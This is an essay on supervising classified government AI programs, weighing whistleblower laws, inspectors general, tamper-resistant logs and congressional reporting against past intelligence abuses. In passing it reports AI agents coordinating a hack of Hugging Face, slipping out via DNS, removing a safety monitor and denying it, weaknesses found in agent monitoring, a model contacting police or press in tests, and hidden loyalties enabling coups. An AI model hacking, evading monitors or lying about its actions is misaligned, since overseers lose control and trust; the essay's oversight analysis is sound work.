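The companies that build advanced AI also keep secrets, most of them commercial, but since 2024 the public has learned about several of their failures. The public will probably learn less about a classified AI effort, which means the development or use of advanced AI inside a secret government program or by companies working for one. An engineer who talks about an employer's mistakes may lose a job or some shares, but one who talks about a classified program may go to prison.

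### How AI companies' failures came out

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused would lose shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the promise covered even facts that were already public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes one researcher who refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. They wrote that whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

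In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI published its own account of the incident and let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions that METR points out.

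A company can hardly hide an attack when the victim has its own records, so this was an easy test of OpenAI's candor. A harder test was an incident that probably nobody outside the company would have noticed, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address book, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI published a report on it, which Rein (2026) cites in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. Readers still can't tell how many similar incidents AI companies have kept to themselves.

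*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported in October 2026 that two outsiders with deep access had found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the outsiders have not checked the patches, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders with enough access can evidently find faults first. OpenAI chose to give these two that access, and the managers of a classified program would have to make the same choice or be ordered to let outsiders in.

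### What is public about classified AI

In 2024 Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon's cloud division agreed to host Anthropic's model, Claude, for the government. For a while Claude was one of the only language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). In the summer of 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its whole workforce (DefenseScoop 2026). Within five months the platform had more than 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents, according to ExecutiveGov.

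On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributes Anthropic's exclusion to a dispute over the company's safety restrictions on military use. By early September a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Faegre Drinker, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back*, 2026).

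OpenAI has published part of its own agreement. The department understands one clause to forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources.

All of this concerns the use of models that companies built, and none of these announcements mentions a secret government program to build one. Outsiders would see the same thing whether no such program existed or its managers had kept it quiet.

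Who oversees the AI depends on which agency uses it. The armed services committees and the Pentagon's inspector general oversee military uses, while the intelligence committees and the intelligence agencies' own inspectors general oversee intelligence uses. The surveillance court would see an AI system only if it were used in surveillance that needs the court's approval. The Pentagon also plans a working group of leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and its own offices, but all its members would be taking part in the effort, so it could not serve as an outside check.

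The Pentagon puts its most sensitive work into "special access programs". For some of these, the law lets the defense secretary inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee, much like the gang of eight arrangement. ExecutiveGov reports that Oracle already supplies cloud and AI services for special access programs. An AI project could therefore be legal, properly funded and known to fewer than a dozen members of Congress.

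### Would a government program be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI. He thought private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies. He also thought AI this powerful should be under an established chain of command, checked by the courts, Congress and the Constitution, rather than under the head of a startup.

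His point about spies is strong, because intelligence agencies have decades of experience vetting staff and isolating networks. The point about accountability also has some force. A government program would have, at least on paper, a legally protected inspector general and a general duty to keep a congressional committee informed, while an AI company has neither.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes the opposite side. It argues that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could do much of that work instead. The paper also warns that a handful of people could have sole access to the best systems, or that developers could build in a hidden loyalty that security tests miss. Its proposed remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties,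 sharing access among several institutions, and buying AI for critical uses from several suppliers. The Pentagon's eight agreements partly achieve the last of these.

In an earlier article, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson doubted that a single national project would be more secure, because it would be a more tempting target.

Nothing in the history of US intelligence abuses comes close to a coup, but it has mattered that officials could refuse to take part. President Bush changed the warrantless wiretapping program in 2004 because several of his appointees were about to resign. If software had done their jobs, he would not have faced that pressure.

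The record also counts against part of Aschenbrenner's argument. The checks he relies on did not end the wiretapping or the bulk collection of phone records before the public found out, and they worked much better on the FBI's publicly known powers. Secrecy therefore seems to matter more than whether the government or a company is in charge. An acknowledged government project with published rules might be easier to supervise than today's AI companies, but a project whose existence was secret would almost certainly be harder.

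### Burglars, leakers and reporters

The 1971 burglars carried secret FBI files out in suitcases. A classified AI effort would keep its records on guarded networks, so the nearest equivalent is a computer break-in, and many of the people best able to carry one out work for foreign governments. These hackers would usually keep what they learned to themselves. If they published it to embarrass the United States, officials could dismiss the documents as forgeries, a claim that is more believable now that AI has made good forgeries easy to make.

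An accident is more likely to reach the public. The plane that crashed in Nicaragua in 1986 left wreckage that nobody could deny, and an AI agent that escaped from a classified network and broke into a company's computers would leave traces there, though the company might not be able to tell whose agent it was. An escape would also reveal only that officials had lost control of a system, not that they were deliberately misusing one that did what they wanted.

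Leaks exposed many of the largest abuses, and AI could make leaks rarer. Software could now do most of the reading, sorting and filing in a surveillance program like the Army's. Under the simple formula for leaks, replacing nine-tenths of a program's staff makes the expected time until a leak ten times as long. The first jobs to disappear may also be the ones that matter most for exposing abuses, since leakers such as John O'Brien, an Army sergeant, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, did not make policy.

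An AI system might conceivably object in their place. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests where its Claude Opus 4 model was told to take initiative and given the means, the model sometimes tried to alert the police or the press to serious wrongdoing by its users. No agency would allow that on a secret network, and they would have good reason, because a model can misread what it sees and has few ways to check. Officials might accept a model that refused plainly illegal instructions and recorded the refusal for an inspector general.

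AI engineers may also be more willing to talk than intelligence officers. Many of them come from a field where people publish their work, and they can easily find another job. The eight companies on the Pentagon's list and their contractors probably employ many people who know something about the classified work. But the logs that record what AI agents do can also record which files an employee opens, and investigators already use such logs to identify leakers.

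A whole company might also object. ITT objected privately to the copying of telegrams in 1945, but then gave in. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, but the company lost its place on the classified networks as a result, which may deter other suppliers from objecting.

Reporters could start with things that are hard to hide. Training a large model takes a big data center, a lot of electricity and thousands of scarce chips, and satellite images or a utility's filings can reveal such a building. Researchers who suddenly stop publishing are another clue. These clues would show that a project exists and roughly how big it is, but not what officials do with the result. Using an existing model to sort through Americans' messages might not require a new data center.

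Visible signs of a secret project are also of little use if overseers accept the first refusal to explain them. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, asked about an enormous plant being built in Washington State, which was going to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. The secretary of war told him that it was secret, and Truman dropped the question, as he had good reason to do in wartime.

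### Lawsuits, inspectors and Congress

Few people harmed by a classified AI system would know it. If a model read a woman's messages and marked her as a risk, she would not notice, just as people did not notice the NSA copying their telegrams. If she sued without evidence that the system had singled her out, she would probably lose, as the people who challenged NSA surveillance did in 2013.

Records requests are little use against a secret that nobody suspects, and they could become even less useful. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill sent to the full Senate on 20 May, would set up a trial program in which the NSA and AI companies share intelligence about foreign threats. Anything the companies told the government under the program would be exempt from records requests, and the government would have no discretion to release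 it. The exemption is understandable, because companies won't describe their weak points if rivals can request the file.

Suppliers make better plaintiffs than private citizens. The Pentagon's blacklisting clearly harmed Anthropic, which had the money to fight it. But that case was about being excluded from the work. A company working inside a secret program would risk losing its contract if it sued over what it saw there.

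Inspectors general have the most to gain from AI. People often leave no record of what they did or why, but a well-designed system can log every instruction an AI agent receives and every action it takes. Search logs have already helped auditors catch misuse at the NSA and the FBI. Rein points out that the recent AI incidents also left extensive evidence in logs and in the reasoning that models write out as they work. The inspectors who examined the FBI's national security letters could check only 293 of them, but with AI they might have checked them all.

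Auditors need a rule to check the logs against. The surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement provides one, but it forbids only deliberate surveillance, and most of the violations inspectors found at the FBI and the NSA were careless. Logs are also useless if the inspector general has not heard of the program, or keeps quiet about it after President Trump dismissed so many other inspectors general.

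Congress has reacted quickly to AI failures that became public. In July, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", whose witnesses included METR's president (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That subcommittee usually deals with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census, but this is not a bad sign, because Senator Ervin's investigation of the Army also came from a subcommittee with no special responsibility for the subject. However, both subcommittees were responding to public alarm.

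A draft House bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to a patrol because it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Even if it passed, auditors examining a company's commercial models might never see the versions that run on classified networks.

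### What the law offers insiders

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Most federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law, but the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Intelligence employees have a separate law, which Congress extended to their contractors in 2018. It protects reports to inspectors general and the intelligence committees, but it leaves enforcement to the president. An AI engineer working on a CIA contract therefore has some protection, but would have to ask the executive branch to enforce it, even when accusing that branch of misconduct.

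The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced, would be the first federal law written for people who work on AI. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager with power to act. Those who won a retaliation case would get their jobs back with double back pay.

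Congress has not passed the bill, as far as the public record shows. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress almost always passes the defense bill, and Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the amendment its best chance. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. The two chambers had not yet agreed on one. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, describes the protections as a proposal.

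The Grassley bill does not mention classified information, and it protects only "lawful" acts. It would probably protect an engineer on a secret program who went to a member of the intelligence committees, but it would not protect one who took the secret to a reporter or an uncleared official. Enforcement would also be awkward, because a claim starts at the Labor Department and can end before a jury, and the government could withhold the evidence as a state secret.

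Another gap is that the bill restrains employers, but the government decides who holds a clearance. An engineer who loses a clearance usually loses the job too, and judges have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. The bill would most help people with concerns about unclassified work.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list other people it would leave out. The bill would not protect researchers at outside organizations who test a company's models, because they are neither employees nor contractors of that company. It also would not protect someone who refused an order that seemed illegal, or who went public after every official route had failed. Gitau and colleagues also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employer could point to almost any response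 and argue that the employee had no case.

California's law took effect at the start of 2026 and requires some AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that the law protects warnings about safety only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and that late amendments narrowed the group of people it covers. A state also cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets.

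Two other bills deal with classified information. An intelligence employee who wants to take an urgent complaint to the intelligence committees must first ask the agency's director how to do so securely, and a director who never answers can block the complaint. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would let the employee go ahead after seven days. Representative Rashida Tlaib's bill of March 2026 would allow people charged with leaking to argue in court that they had exposed misconduct. It has not advanced since the day she introduced it, according to Congress.wiki.

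### Six measures and the failures they might have prevented

Most proposals for supervising secret AI work resemble decades-old ideas for supervising intelligence agencies, so past failures are a fair test of them.

| Measure | A failure it might have prevented or shortened | A failure it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure to cleared recipients | CIA officers' silence about Oliver North's supply network | Bulk collection of phone records, which the cleared recipients thought lawful |
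| Technically expert inspectors with standing access | Nearly three years of broken phone-record rules at the NSA | CIA mail opening, which inspectors saw and treated as settled policy |
| Outside evaluators | The Justice Department's reliance on FBI summaries in its 1974 study of COINTELPRO | NSA copying of telegrams, which no evaluator would have known to examine |
| Tamper-resistant records | Destruction of the CIA's interrogation tapes | Warrantless wiretapping, which the few people with access to the records let continue |
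| Duties to inform full committees | Senator Rockefeller's inability to consult colleagues or staff about the wiretapping | Iran-contra, when officials lied to the committees |
| Timed declassification | Votes in 2010 and 2011 to renew the phone-record powers while the court's criticism was secret | The CIA's secret prisons, which opened and closed within five years |

To make a protected disclosure, an employee has to find a recipient who has not already approved the program, which is difficult when even the list of cleared people is secret. The managers of a classified AI program could give everyone who joins it the names of a cleared investigator in an inspector general's office and a cleared aide on a congressional committee. William Binney and other NSA employees knew where to go, but the FBI later investigated them as suspected leakers, so these names are little use unless the employee's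 job and clearance are also protected.

Expert inspectors would help when an agency doesn't fully understand its own systems, a problem that AI makes worse. In 2009 no single person at the NSA fully understood how its phone-record system worked, and even the developers of a large AI model can't fully explain why it does what it does. Inspectors would need their own engineers, but AI companies can easily offer those engineers more money.

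Standing access would help inspectors find programs that managers hide from them. An AI program has to get its computing power from somebody, so inspectors who could see the usage records for the government's classified computers could compare them with the official list of AI projects and look for users who were not on the list. No similar records would have exposed the collection of telegrams, which took only a courier with a few reels of tape. This check could still miss a project that ran on a company's own machines or used very little computing power.

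The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would be a modest start on outside evaluation. It would have the NSA run a subsidized facility where academic and private researchers could test companies' models before deployment, if the companies agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published only as far as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. The researchers might well find security flaws, and perhaps a hidden loyalty, but laboratory tests would not show what officials later did with a model. The NSA would also control the researchers' access, which would give them a reason to avoid criticizing the agency.

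The same bill tells the director of national intelligence to consider rules for logging everything AI agents do to intelligence data, but doesn't require the director to adopt them. A review would also examine whether officials can trace each action to a cleared person on whose behalf the agent acted. Logging and tracing would make responsibility easier to establish than it was for the assassination plots, where the Senate's investigators never established whether any president had given the order. A separate process for tracking AI incidents would cover breaches of a system's security, so a system that illegally spied on Americans without such a breach would not count as an incident.

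Logs are of little use if somebody can alter them. Rein argues that the systems that record what agents do deserve the same protection as critical security equipment, because the agents may try to interfere with them. Constantin mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Officials may tamper with records too. The head of the CIA's clandestine service had the interrogation tapes destroyed. Keeping a second copy of the logs with an inspector general, where neither the agents nor the program's managers could change it, would guard against both risks, although each extra copy also gives foreign spies another chance to steal the logs.

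The committee's bill would require the intelligence agencies to send both intelligence committees a classified report twice a year on any new kind of AI use they were considering for the coming year. This goes further than past practice, because the full committees would learn of a use before it began, whereas in 1973 four legislators heard about the CIA's misdeeds afterwards and kept quiet. Military programs outside the intelligence agencies would not have to report. The agencies would also write the reports themselves, so a committee would need its own technical staff and some access to the logs to find out what the agencies had omitted.

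Officials might behave differently if a timetable for declassification led them to expect their decisions to become public within a few years, though it would not reveal abuses before then. The law on surveillance court opinions is a useful precedent, since the opinion about the FBI's improper searches came out after thirteen months. The committee's bill would require officials to tell Congress when they declassify something, but it would not set a deadline for declassification.

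Even a five-year deadline would be slow for AI, because several generations of models will have been replaced by then. Under a better rule, the government could keep a program's technical details secret for as long as they were sensitive, but disclose its existence, its legal basis and the limits on its use at the start. Managers would object that an adversary learns something even from the name of a program, and for a few programs they would be right.
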